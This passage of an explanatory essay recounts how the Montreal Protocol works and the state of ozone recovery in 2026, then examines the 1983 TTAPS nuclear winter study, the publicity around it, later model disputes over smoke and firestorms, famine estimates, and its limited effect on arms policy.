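On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused a request from three senators to honour the 1975 promise, writing that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. The panel reported on 15 March, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The panel's findings are the obvious explanation for the change. Some critics say that the company simply wanted a market for its more expensive substitutes, and that motive may well have made the decision easier. But DuPont had the same motive on 4 March, with the treaty already signed, so it can't explain why the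 company changed its position in those three weeks.

### How the treaty works

The negotiators expected the science to change, so they wrote a treaty that could change with it. Panels of experts review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years, and their assessments go directly to the governments that can alter the treaty. The scientific panel's timetable for 2026, which NOAA published, included outside review of the second drafts in April and a July meeting in Geneva to review the executive summary.

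A two-thirds majority of those governments can tighten the timetable for a chemical already on the list, and the change binds every member without new ratification. In practice they have decided by consensus. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country has to ratify. In 1990 members agreed to end production of the main CFCs in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. The list has grown from 8 chemicals to more than 90.

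Trade rules gave countries a reason to join the treaty. Members could not buy CFCs from nonmembers, and later restrictions also covered CFC exports to nonmembers and trade with them in products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. As membership grew, a country that stayed out to keep making CFCs would have had fewer customers.

Poorer countries needed incentives to join as well as the threat of lost trade. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick early on, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year received ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the members also created a fund, paid for by the industrial countries, to help with the cost of switching. China and India joined the treaty soon afterwards. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, members agreed in November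 2026 on a fund budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left unspent from earlier years.

The treaty has been in force since 1989 and now has 198 members, so it counts as durable policy. As a side effect, many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, members agreed in Kigali to reduce HFCs as well. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) projects that this will avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, and reports that 175 members have ratified it.

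### The ozone layer in 2026

The treaty's members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Concentrations of these substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, measured against the level before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's release *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the treaty's 2022 assessment, as cited in the release. The executive summary of the next assessment is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

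The size of the ozone hole in any one year is weak evidence of recovery, because it can change greatly from one year to the next. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its peak, the ozone loss over Antarctica was 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole, however, was the largest in a decade and the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, covering an average of 25 million square kilometres during the peak season.

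NOAA (2026) attributes the difference mainly to weather. Waves of air from lower in the atmosphere usually disturb the polar vortex, but they were weak in August and September 2026, so a larger area stayed cold enough for the destructive clouds. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000. The 2026 hole was also shallower than other large holes. Opponents of the treaty could still publicise it to support their case, much as supporters could publicise the 2025 hole.

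Long-term patterns are much more convincing evidence of recovery than a run of small ozone holes. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) compared ozone changes at different heights and in different months with the pattern that models predict from falling levels of ozone-depleting chemicals. They found that the match was too good for natural variation to explain.

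The most serious new problem comes from an exemption in the treaty. Chemical companies may still make ozone-depleting substances as feedstocks, the raw materials for other products. Governments allowed this on the assumption that only 0.5% would leak and that production would decline. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that emissions are typically 3.6% of production, about seven times the assumed rate, and find that production has been rising. They report that leaks at that rate could delay the recovery of ozone over the middle latitudes by about 7 years (range 6 to 11). This would slow the recovery rather than reverse it, and governments could limit the delay by tightening the exemption.

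The treaty's members will need air measurements to detect unreported emissions. In 2018, researchers discovered from air samples that somebody was releasing large amounts of CFC-11, years after production was supposed to have ended. Other scientists traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. Today, the amounts of HFC-23, a by-product of chemical manufacturing, that countries report also do not match what scientists find in the air. Yet the monitoring network is shrinking, and the World Meteorological Organization has warned that the ability to track ozone's long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). At their meeting in November 2026, the treaty's members discussed new stations in poorly covered regions, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on how host countries would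 run them.

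## What did the 1983 nuclear winter study find, and how was it publicised?

Paul Crutzen, who later shared the Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, came upon the effect now called nuclear winter while studying the ozone layer. In 1982 *Ambio*, the environmental journal of the Swedish Academy of Sciences, asked him to write about the atmosphere for an issue on nuclear war. The peace movement was growing quickly, and the journalist Jonathan Schell had recently argued that a nuclear war could end human life by destroying ozone. Crutzen and the American chemist John Birks found no large loss of ozone in the journal's scenario, because warheads had become smaller since the 1950s and their fireballs would carry less ozone-destroying gas into the stratosphere. In *Nuclear winter*, a study of how politics affected this research, Martin (1988) reports that the two chemists then happened to think about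 smoke.

Crutzen and Birks estimated that if a war set fire to a million square kilometres of forest, the smoke would cut noon sunlight at the ground by at least half, and possibly by more than 99%, and would probably last for weeks. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) quotes their conclusion that harvests could probably feed only a small part of the surviving population. Crutzen and Birks added that burning cities and oil stores might produce even more smoke, but they left the fall in temperature for others to calculate. *Ambio*'s editors had chosen the general question for its political importance, but nobody had asked for a finding about smoke.

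### From warheads to cold

Five American scientists made the temperature calculation: Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, an astronomer famous for his television series *Cosmos*. Their initials gave the study its nickname, TTAPS. When the spacecraft Mariner 9 reached Mars during a global dust storm in 1971, Sagan and his colleagues saw that the dust warmed the air and cooled the ground. They later used the same physics to calculate the cooling caused by volcanic eruptions on Earth, and their results were close to the measurements. Turco, who coined the term "nuclear winter", was an expert on the effects of nuclear weapons.

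In *Nuclear winter*, Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983) began with a war scenario. In their baseline case, 10,400 explosions release 5,000 megatons (equivalent to 5 billion tonnes of TNT), a little under 40% of the combined American and Soviet arsenals. More than half of the total yield explodes at ground level, mostly against hardened military targets such as missile silos. A fifth of the total yield hits cities and industry.

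The next step was to estimate the smoke. The group multiplied the area burned by the fuel consumed per unit of area, the share of that fuel that turns into smoke and the share of the smoke that rain doesn't wash out at once. Levi and Rothman, in *Nuclear winter*, a 1985 review in the magazine *Physics Today*, set out the inputs:

| | Forests | City centres | Outer cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area burned (km²) | 500,000 | 12,000 | 228,000 |
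| Fuel burned (g/cm²) | 0.5 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Share of fuel turned into fine smoke | 3.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Share of smoke left after rain | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Smoke (million tonnes) | 81 | 14 | 115 |

Smouldering fires brought the total smoke to about 225 million tonnes. Most of the smoke would rise only into the lower atmosphere, where rain normally removes it within a few weeks. Firestorms, which the group expected in the innermost 5% of the burning urban area, would send some of it higher. The ground-level explosions would also throw up 960 million tonnes of dust, and the finest dust can stay in the stratosphere for more than a year. The group expected the clouds to circle the northern middle latitudes within one or two weeks. To simplify the calculation, they assumed that the smoke and dust spread immediately and evenly over the Northern Hemisphere.

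How much sunlight gets through depends on the cloud's optical depth, *τ*. If *M* is the mass of soot, *k* the area of light that each gram absorbs and *A* the area the soot covers, then

*τ* = *kM* / *A*, and the share of direct sunlight that gets through is e^(−*τ*).

As an illustration, with round inputs that are not the study's own, suppose that 100 million tonnes of soot (10¹⁴ grams) absorb 5 square metres per gram and cover the Northern Hemisphere, which has an area of 2.55 × 10¹⁴ square metres:

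*τ* = (5 × 10¹⁴) / (2.55 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.0, and e^(−1.96) ≈ 0.14.

About 14% of direct sunlight reaches the ground when the sun is overhead. When the sun is 60 degrees from overhead, its light passes through twice as much soot, and only 2% reaches the ground. The 100 million tonnes is plausible, since Crutzen, Galbally and Bruhl (1984), in *Atmospheric Effects From Post-Nuclear Fires*, estimated that the fires could produce more. TTAPS assumed about twice as much smoke, but also that each gram would absorb the light falling on only 2 square metres, which gives an optical depth of 1.6 for absorption alone.

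Soot blocks sunlight but lets most of the Earth's infrared heat escape to space, so the smoky air warms while the ground cools. In the baseline case, daylight fell to a few per cent of normal. Land temperatures dropped by about 35°C, to −23°C after three weeks, and stayed below freezing for three months. With dust but no smoke, they dropped by at most 7°C, so smoke caused the extreme cold, and the dust made it last longer. Researchers still follow the same sequence from scenario to fires to emissions, as in the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025).

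### The 100-megaton war

The study's most surprising result came from a much smaller simulated war, in which 1,000 warheads explode over city centres with a total yield of 100 megatons, less than 1% of the arsenals. This war still produced about 60% as much smoke as the baseline and two months of freezing temperatures.

Levi and Rothman found that for this case the group had assumed twice as much fuel per unit of area as in its baseline, doubled the share of each city that counts as centre and more than doubled the smoke that remains in the air. Together these changes produced nearly ten times as much smoke as the baseline assumptions would have. Sagan, in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, described the attack as burning the centres of 100 major cities, but Levi and Rothman calculated that the burned area was about a tenth of the total area of some 1,000 cities. These were nearly all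 the cities in the developed countries with more than 100,000 people, and more than 500 million people lived in them.

### A planet without oceans

The TTAPS climate model was one-dimensional. It tracked heat and light up and down a single average column of air, with no winds to move smoke sideways. It also used the average sunlight for the whole year, so it could not distinguish a war in July from one in January. Its temperatures were for a planet covered entirely by land. The group estimated separately that oceans would make the drop about 30% smaller in the middle of continents and 70% smaller near coasts, which would reduce a 35°C drop to about 25°C inland and 10°C on the coast. Sagan reported that a fall of 12 to 15°C would wipe out American wheat and maize, so the corrected inland drop would still be catastrophic for farms.

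Assuming an even cloud also exaggerated the early darkness. If the soot in the illustration covered only half of the hemisphere, 2% of the light would get through over that half and all of it over the other, averaging 51% instead of 14%. This error would shrink as winds spread the smoke. Other omissions worked in the opposite direction. Warm, smoky air above cold ground is very stable, so the soot might stay up longer than in the model.

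The amount of smoke was the largest uncertainty. When Levi and Rothman combined the plausible ranges for each input, their estimates ran from 4 to 318 million tonnes. If each gram absorbs as much light as TTAPS assumed, 97% of overhead sunlight gets through the smaller amount and about 8% gets through the larger.

Other scientists soon reported similar cooling. In *Nuclear War*, MacCracken (1983) presented a preliminary estimate from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, at a meeting in Sicily that August. An internal Livermore study from the same year estimated up to 30°C of cooling over land and at least 90% less light, according to a National Security Archive posting republished by Portside (2024). Early two- and three-dimensional models gave results reasonably consistent with TTAPS, though generally with less cooling. They assumed about as much soot as TTAPS or more,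 so their agreement supported the climate physics but did little to confirm the smoke estimate.

### The campaign

From 22 to 26 April 1983, nearly 100 scientists reviewed the findings at a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Forty biologists also met that month to consider how the cold and dark would affect living things. Martin reports that, after comments on a draft, the group corrected a factor-of-two error in its smoke estimate and halved the baseline war from 10,000 to 5,000 megatons. The two changes cancelled out, so the baseline result stayed the same. The lower figure was in line with earlier studies of nuclear war, even if the cancellation looks convenient.

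The organisers of a planned public conference hired a public relations firm, Porter Novelli, in the same month. Its chairman later put the cost of the campaign at $100,000, according to *Nuclear Winter*, a critical article in *Reason* by the physician Howard Maccabee. The firm promoted the conference, sought television and magazine coverage, and recruited artists to paint the frozen Earth. Meanwhile, Sagan submitted the TTAPS paper to the journal *Science*.

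Most Americans first heard of nuclear winter on Sunday 30 October from *Parade*, a newspaper supplement whose circulation Martin puts at 30 million. In *Nuclear Winter*, Sagan (1983) told readers that land temperatures would drop to −25°C, that even a 100-megaton war could cause the cold and dark, and that human extinction was a real possibility. He acknowledged that the group might have missed something that would make the effects milder, but thought it more likely that anything they had missed would add to the harm. A box headed "Something you can do" suggested writing to President Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov.

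The conference opened in Washington the next day, with 500 participants and about 100 media representatives. Sagan presented the climate results, and Paul Ehrlich, whose earlier predictions of famine had not come true, presented the biological results. During a 90-minute satellite link, Soviet scientists in Moscow compared findings with the Americans. Maccabee quotes Ehrlich as saying there was "no need to hang tough, wait for more research".

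Sagan wrote a longer essay for policy makers in *Foreign Affairs*, citing the scientific papers as still in press. *Science* published them on 23 December, nearly eight weeks after the *Parade* article. The TTAPS group called its results "necessarily imprecise" in the abstract of *Nuclear winter* and gave a range of −15 to −25°C for land temperatures, but *Parade*'s readers had seen only the colder end of that range.

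The companion paper, by Ehrlich and 19 co-authors, including Sagan, was more extreme. It used a severe 10,000-megaton case, on the grounds that decision-makers should know about the wars most likely to do lasting damage. That is a fair reason to study a worst case, but the paper's warning about human extinction had little support. Martin points out that the paper raised the possibility only in its summary and conclusion, and never explained how everyone would die. He suggests Tasmania as a counterexample, an island far to the south with hydroelectric power, a modest population and many sheep.

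### Sagan's threshold

Sagan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that a war would cause a climatic catastrophe above a rough threshold of about 100 million tonnes of smoke, or between 500 and 2,000 warheads. The superpowers had about 18,000 strategic warheads. Cutting well below the threshold would, he argued, rule out nuclear winter even if a computer fault, a miscalculation or a mad leader started a war. He wrote that about a thousand warheads had been enough for deterrence in the 1950s and 1960s, so both sides could safely cut their arsenals by more than 90%. He also thought that prudent policy should assume a threshold below the low end of his range, which would require a cut of more than 97%.

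He also concluded from the same number that an attacker might freeze even if the victim never fired back, because a convincing first strike on land targets would take at least 2,200 warheads. Missile defence would not help much, he argued, because even if only 5% of 18,000 warheads got through, 900 would still explode.

The TTAPS paper gave this threshold weak support. The main evidence that so few warheads could be enough was the 100-megaton case, which relied on special assumptions about smoke. Under the baseline assumptions, the same 1,000 warheads would have produced roughly 15 million tonnes of smoke, far below Sagan's threshold. The dimming formula also has no sudden step. With the illustrative inputs above, 25 million tonnes of soot let through 61% of direct sunlight, 50 million let through 37%, and 200 million let through 2%. Crops might still fail abruptly once temperatures fell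 below freezing, but the number of warheads is a poor measure of that risk because the amount of smoke depends on which places burn. Sagan did call the threshold crude and very rough.

Even a firm threshold would not have settled policy, which also depended on judgements about military strategy that a climate model can't supply. Maccabee, who had led a group that promoted civil defence, thought the danger of burning cities was a reason to build shelters and to aim smaller, more accurate weapons at military targets. Sagan, who had considered similar proposals, accepted that low-yield warheads that burrow into the ground might avoid a nuclear winter, but he thought they would be ideal for a first strike. He also doubted that anyone could verify a promise to spare cities, since a country could reprogram its missiles an hour after the inspectors left.

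### Whether to wait

The argument for going public early was that waiting for proof was unsafe. Sagan noted that experiments could not verify the long-term effects of nuclear war, "at least not more than once". Both superpowers were adding warheads, and scientists had underestimated nuclear weapons before. A 1954 test at Bikini Atoll had about twice the expected yield and dropped fallout on people more than 200 kilometres away. In a second *Parade* article, in 1984, Sagan added that a secret doomsday machine deters nobody. Publicity might reduce the risk of war, since leaders would be less likely to order a first strike if they knew it could destroy their own country.

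Maccabee admired the TTAPS study as science, but he objected to a publicity campaign that began before other scientists could read it. He wrote that most scientists thought such an arrangement looked more like stock-market manipulation or hidden politics than honest inquiry. John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, wanted scientists to understand the assumptions better before anyone discussed the consequences. Jonathan Katz, a physicist on a National Research Council panel that reviewed the subject in 1984, complained of "partisans claiming that it is settled". Officials soon made similar charges. The Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes with Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study* reports that the Pentagon's Richard Perle told Congress he had not heard "a word of science" from Sagan.

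The timing seems a less serious fault than these critics claimed. Many scientists had reviewed the work in April, and the public had the full paper within two months. Rowland and Molina had waited for their paper to appear before they called for a ban on CFCs, but the MIT team had published *The Limits to Growth* well before its technical report. Sagan's overconfidence was a more serious problem. He opened the *Foreign Affairs* essay by saying that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence than other claims, and then reported "no significant disagreement in the conclusions", although the calculations that agreed had used similar amounts of smoke. He also acknowledged that moving air might reduce the cooling by about 30%, but left this out of his later discussion to provide "a small margin of safety". It would have been reasonable to allow for that uncertainty when deciding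 how many weapons to keep, but Sagan built the margin into the temperatures instead, so his policy argument relied on a colder world than his own best estimate.

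## Did the nuclear winter findings hold up, and did they change policy?

Within three years of the TTAPS paper, better climate models predicted milder cold, and twenty years later, still better models predicted that the cold would last much longer. No model has established how much smoke burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere, and the chance of famine in countries far from the war depends mainly on that amount.

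### The 1985 review

In early 1983, before the public had heard of nuclear winter, the Pentagon asked the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academy of Sciences, to assess the problem. The committee included Toon and Turco of TTAPS, Crutzen's co-author Birks, and Katz, who later complained about partisans. Its report, dated 1985, came out in December 1984.

The committee's baseline war used 6,500 megatons, about half of the world's arsenals. The committee assumed that fires would burn three-quarters of the fuel in the affected parts of cities, that 4% of this fuel would become smoke, and that rain would immediately remove half of the smoke. Adding forest fires brought the total to 180 million tonnes of smoke, within a plausible range of 20 to 650 million. The committee did not endorse a particular temperature, but it found a "clear possibility" of severe effects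 across much of the northern temperate zone, unless some quantity lay near the mild end of its range or the members had overlooked something.

Some reviewers of the draft thought the only valid conclusion was that nobody could yet calculate the effects. The committee published its numbers anyway, partly because readers might mistake a report without conclusions for a refutation. *The Prepared Release Statement from the NAS Study* (Knox, 1984) contains the committee's summary and a memo by Knox, a Livermore scientist. He thought the committee had played down the uncertainty about smoke from fires, but he was relieved that the report was as good as it was.

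He had reason to worry about the smoke. A Pentagon-funded study of 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities found that a war in July would produce 30 times less wildfire smoke than TTAPS had assumed, and a war in January almost 300 times less. But only about a third of the smoke in TTAPS came from forests, and this correction would not change the estimate for cities.

### From winter to autumn

The next models included winds, oceans and seasons. In *Nuclear winter reappraised*, Thompson and Schneider (1986) used a three-dimensional model at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado and found much milder and shorter cooling, closer to autumn than to winter. Heat from the oceans warmed the land, and rain washed out much of the smoke. They judged the chance of a global apocalypse "vanishingly low" and saw no plausible threshold of the kind Sagan had proposed. They still expected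 a summer war to damage harvests in countries that had not been bombed.

Their result narrowed the range of possible outcomes less than it seemed to, because estimates of the smoke were still very uncertain. *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (1986), by Joyce Penner of Livermore, showed that the published estimates allowed either fairly minor or massive effects on climate.

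Critics took the milder result to mean that the theory had failed. In the Wall Street Journal, Seitz (1986), in *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, declared it dead, grouping it with the "Population Bomb". (This was Russell Seitz, not the Frederick Seitz who had worked for the tobacco company.) *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016) collects other complaints, including the climatologist Kerry Emanuel's remark that the subject had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity." Sagan's campaign had invited some of this criticism, but the critics dismissed the theory too early. Models from the early 1990s still predicted that the land would cool by an average of 10 to 20°C, according to *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review by analysts at Johns Hopkins University.

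### The Kuwait fires

In January 1991, during the war against Iraq, Sagan warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might rise high enough to disrupt the climate and harvests of South Asia. Fred Singer, who later attacked the EPA's report on passive smoking, debated him on television and predicted that the smoke would stay low and wash out within days.

Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells, and the last fire burned until November. Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke flew research aircraft through the smoke that spring. The smoke absorbed at least three-quarters of the sunlight over parts of the Gulf, and temperatures beneath it fell by several degrees. But the wells gave off less smoke than expected, the smoke was less black, and it did not rise high or last long. Hobbs and Radke concluded that its global effects were probably insignificant. Sagan later included the prediction in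 a published list of his mistakes.

The warning about Asia was therefore a false alarm, but the episode is much weaker evidence about nuclear war. The wells produced about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day and would have taken four years to produce the 5 million tonnes that later studies assume for a war between India and Pakistan. They also burned as hundreds of separate fires, whereas a firestorm is a single mass fire whose rising column can carry smoke far higher. The episode mainly shows that Sagan again relied on the worse end of an uncertain range when he spoke in public.

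### Smaller wars, higher smoke

Research had almost stopped by 1994. It revived in 2007, when Toon, Alan Robock of Rutgers University and their colleagues simulated a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty Hiroshima-sized bombs over cities. The researchers assumed 5 million tonnes of soot would reach the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere. In the simulation, the world cooled by an average of 1.25°C and got 10% less rain and snow, and the cooling lasted for years.

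The dimming formula used earlier for TTAPS shows how so little soot could matter. If each gram absorbs the light falling on 5 square metres and the soot covers the whole Earth (5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres), then

*τ* = (5 × 5 × 10¹²) / (5.1 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 0.05,

so the ground loses about 5% of its direct sunlight. That would hardly matter for a few weeks. In the newer models, however, sunlight heats the soot and lifts it into the stratosphere, where no rain can remove it. Real smoke has since done the same thing on a smaller scale. In 2017 smoke from forest fires in British Columbia rose from about 12 to 23 kilometres within two months.

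The group also simulated the superpower war again, with 150 million tonnes of soot. Global temperatures fell by 7 to 8°C for years and were still 4°C below normal after a decade. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* misleadingly contrasts this fall with the −25°C predicted in 1983, as if the predicted cooling had shrunk by two-thirds. The newer figure is a change averaged over the whole planet, including the oceans, while −25°C was a temperature reached on land. In the newer simulation, summer temperatures fell by more than 20°C over much of North America and by more than 30°C over much of Eurasia.

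### Fuel, firestorms and height

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, reported that the India–Pakistan war would cause no nuclear winter. They assumed the same number of bombs as the earlier studies and used the same climate model as one of them. When they put 5 million tonnes of soot at the height that Robock's group had assumed, they got similar cooling. When they simulated the fires, these produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not much less than before, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain could wash it out.

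The two sides therefore agree about the climate but disagree about the fires. In a 2019 reply, Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen objected that Reisner's team had based its simulated district on suburban Atlanta, which has far less to burn per hectare than the centre of Karachi or Mumbai. With more fuel, they argued, a firestorm would form and push the smoke higher.

A team at Livermore led by Benjamin Wagman tested this in 2020 by varying the fuel:

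| Fuel burned | Where the soot went | Effect on global climate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 g/cm² | Stayed low and soon washed out | None |
| 16 g/cm² | Reached the stratosphere | Cooling, with reduced sunlight for about 4 years |

In other studies, the soot blocked sunlight for 8 to 15 years, longer than in even Livermore's severe case. TTAPS had assumed fuel loads of 10 g/cm² for city centres and 1.5 g/cm² for the outer parts of cities, a range that covers nearly the whole span between no effect and a serious one. The most useful next step may be to survey what South Asian cities contain and how it burns.

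Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, attributes the dispute to who employs the scientists. He argues that university researchers tend to find severe cooling, while the weapons laboratories play it down because they benefit from an aggressive nuclear strategy. That is a reason to check the laboratories' work, but their record is more mixed than he suggests. The National Security Archive's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024) shows that Livermore's 1983 internal study was in "qualitative accord" with TTAPS. Even Edward Teller, the laboratory's founder and Sagan's fiercest opponent, wrote that nobody had ruled out a nuclear winter. Livermore's 2020 result also supports Robock's side if cities are dense enough. Robock and Toon have a policy aim too, since they have argued in print that only abolishing nuclear weapons will prevent the danger.

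### From soot to famine

Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues published the best-known famine estimates in 2022. They modelled how the cooling from different amounts of soot would affect crops and fisheries, then calculated how many people would have no food by the end of the second year. With 5 million tonnes of soot, the figure was about 255 million. It exceeded 2 billion in the largest wars between India and Pakistan and 5 billion in a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes into the air.

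These projections make the harsh assumptions that international food trade stops and that farmers don't switch to hardier crops. The team also assumed the amount of soot, so the study cannot show whether the fires would produce that much. If Los Alamos is right about the smallest war, most of the 255 million would not starve. The largest war uses 4,400 warheads, more than twice as many as the largest scenario in the National Academies report of 2025.

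Congress had ordered that report in 2021. The committee set out four scenarios, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. It assumed that countries would fire about half their weapons, whereas some earlier studies assumed they would fire all of them. It found that scientists understand the climate fairly well but know much less about fires, ecosystems and how societies would respond. Its main recommendation was that US agencies organise a systematic comparison of models, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

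The committee ran no models of its own, did not connect any of its four scenarios to an outcome, and did not say whether Los Alamos or Robock's group had the better case. Its reason was that uncertainty accumulates at every step, which the National Academies say will "fundamentally constrain" any precise estimate. That is true, but the 1985 committee faced even larger gaps in knowledge and still published a baseline with a range around it. A minister can learn from the newer report what to fund, but not whether a 400-warhead war is likely to cause a famine.

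### Washington's answer

Congress held its first hearing on the subject in September 1982, after the Crutzen and Birks paper, and several more by the end of 1985. It also required the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, to report on what the findings implied for strategy, arms control and civil defence.

Weinberger (1985), in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, accepted that severe cooling was possible. He concluded that this possibility strengthened the case for existing policy, which combined modernised weapons, negotiated cuts and President Reagan's plan for missile defence, whereas Sagan had called for deep cuts. Weinberger suggested that even a partial defence might do more to protect the climate than any cuts the Soviet Union was likely to accept soon. He gave no calculation, though Sagan had at least offered one for the opposite view.

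Weinberger had good reason to refuse to rely on nuclear winter to frighten the Soviet leaders, since nobody knew what they believed about it. His argument about targets was weaker. He wrote that studies that assumed attacks on cities could mislead because the United States did not target civilian populations. But the National Research Council had already allowed for this in its baseline, which had 1,500 megatons aimed at military, economic and political targets that happened to be in or near about 1,000 of the largest urban areas. Those areas would burn even if planners did not intend to attack them.

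Congress asked for the report again in 1986. That year its auditors, the GAO, called nuclear winter a plausible theory with many uncertainties. The main practical result was more research money, as the Pentagon's spending on the subject grew from $400,000 in 1983 to a planned $2.5 million in 1986. The civil defence agency decided that changing its plans would be impractical until the science improved.

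### Moscow's answer

The Soviet government officially held that scientists had proved nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter, but American officials doubted that Soviet scientists had proved anything. Weinberger complained that Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, who had published the best-known Soviet simulation, had used an obsolete American climate model and Western estimates of smoke. Soviet officials had also ignored requests for data from their own nuclear tests and large fires. If Weinberger was right about the model and the smoke estimates, the agreement between American and Soviet scientists that had impressed the 1983 conference was not independent confirmation.

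The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984) drew on foreign scientists, diplomats and a Soviet scientist who had defected. American officials cited its analysis as evidence that Moscow was using the theory for propaganda. Leon Goure, a political scientist, told Congress in 1984 that he saw no public sign that the theory had affected Soviet strategy or civil defence. The Pentagon paid for his follow-up, *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986*.

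All of this evidence comes from one side of the Cold War, and most of it predates March 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev took power. Ross writes that Gorbachev took nuclear winter far more seriously than the Reagan administration did. In a 2000 interview, Gorbachev said that the scientists' models had been a great stimulus to act.

### Did it reduce the arsenals?

Gorbachev's statement is the best evidence that the finding contributed to the arms cuts of the late 1980s. But it is a politician's recollection, more than a decade later, of why he did something admirable. He also had another reason to make the cuts, because the Soviet economy could not support the arms race.

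The treaties' terms suggest other causes. Reagan had proposed similar terms before the TTAPS paper was published. In 1981 he proposed eliminating both sides' land-based intermediate-range missiles, and the 1987 treaty essentially did that. In 1982 he proposed limiting each side to 5,000 ballistic missile warheads, and the 1991 START treaty set the limit at 4,900. START allowed each country 6,000 warheads in all under its counting rules, so the two together could keep at least six times the upper end of Sagan's threshold. Its successor, New START, which ran until February 2026, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. That still allowed a combined total above his range, and none of the treaties restricted attacks on cities.

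The finding may have made Gorbachev more willing to accept terms that Washington had already offered. Nobody has shown more than that, and Scouras and colleagues consider it particularly speculative to call nuclear winter a major cause of the cuts.

### Why officials lost interest

Scouras and colleagues offer four explanations: the Cold War ended, nobody agreed on a practical response, the science stayed uncertain, and politics had tainted the subject from the start. They give most weight to the end of the Cold War.

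Their own count of publications partly undercuts this. The number peaked soon after 1983 and had fallen to one or two a year by 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. The end of the Cold War can explain why research stopped altogether in the 1990s, but not the earlier drop. Official interest also didn't recover much when the danger of nuclear war rose again. The 2021 order for a new study seems to have reflected the concern of only a few members of Congress.

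Uncertainty and politics were both at their worst in 1984, when Congress was most interested, so they are not sufficient explanations either. They mattered more as excuses for officials who disliked Sagan's proposals, who could dismiss them by pointing to the range of smoke estimates or to the *Parade* article.

The lack of a practical response explains more. Acting on thin evidence makes sense only if the action is likely to help, and many officials believed that deep cuts to nuclear arsenals would weaken deterrence and make nuclear war more likely. More research on smoke could not remove that objection. Some smaller steps, such as storing food, did not depend on the theory of deterrence, but they attracted little interest.

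### The public and the United Nations

In January 2023, Paul Ingram of Cambridge University tested whether information about nuclear winter would change public support for nuclear retaliation. He surveyed 3,000 people in Britain and the United States, few of whom had heard much about nuclear winter. All read invented news reports of a Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine, and half also saw graphics about nuclear winter. Fewer than one in five in either country wanted the West to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Support was 16% lower in the United States and 13% lower in Britain among those who had seen the graphics.

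Baseline support was so low that these relative differences amount to only two or three percentage points. With about 750 people in each group, chance could produce a gap of that size in either country. The result suggests that the information slightly reduces support for retaliation, but it doesn't show how a president would react during an attack.

Governments are now returning to the question through the United Nations. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted to create an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote in favour. France, Russia and Britain voted against, and the United States abstained. The Secretary-General appointed 21 members in July 2025. Ross expects the panel's report in 2027, and it would be the first UN study of the subject since 1988. Other groups are working on the same questions. In November 2026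 Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, published *The Effects of a Nuclear War*, a collection of papers from a workshop in Stockholm.

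## How do climate assessments keep findings apart from policy, and does it protect them?

The UN's new panel on nuclear war has no track record yet, but its climate panel, the IPCC, has been advising governments since 1988. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30* describes the panel's mandate as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. IPCC authors may write that limiting warming to 2°C would require a certain cut in emissions, but not that governments should make the cut. The rules that maintain this separation have mostly kept governments from rewriting the science, but they cannot protect the laws that governments base on it. In February 2026 the United States repealed the legal basis for its climate regulations without disputing, in its final decision, that greenhouse gases are warming the planet.

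### How the IPCC writes a report

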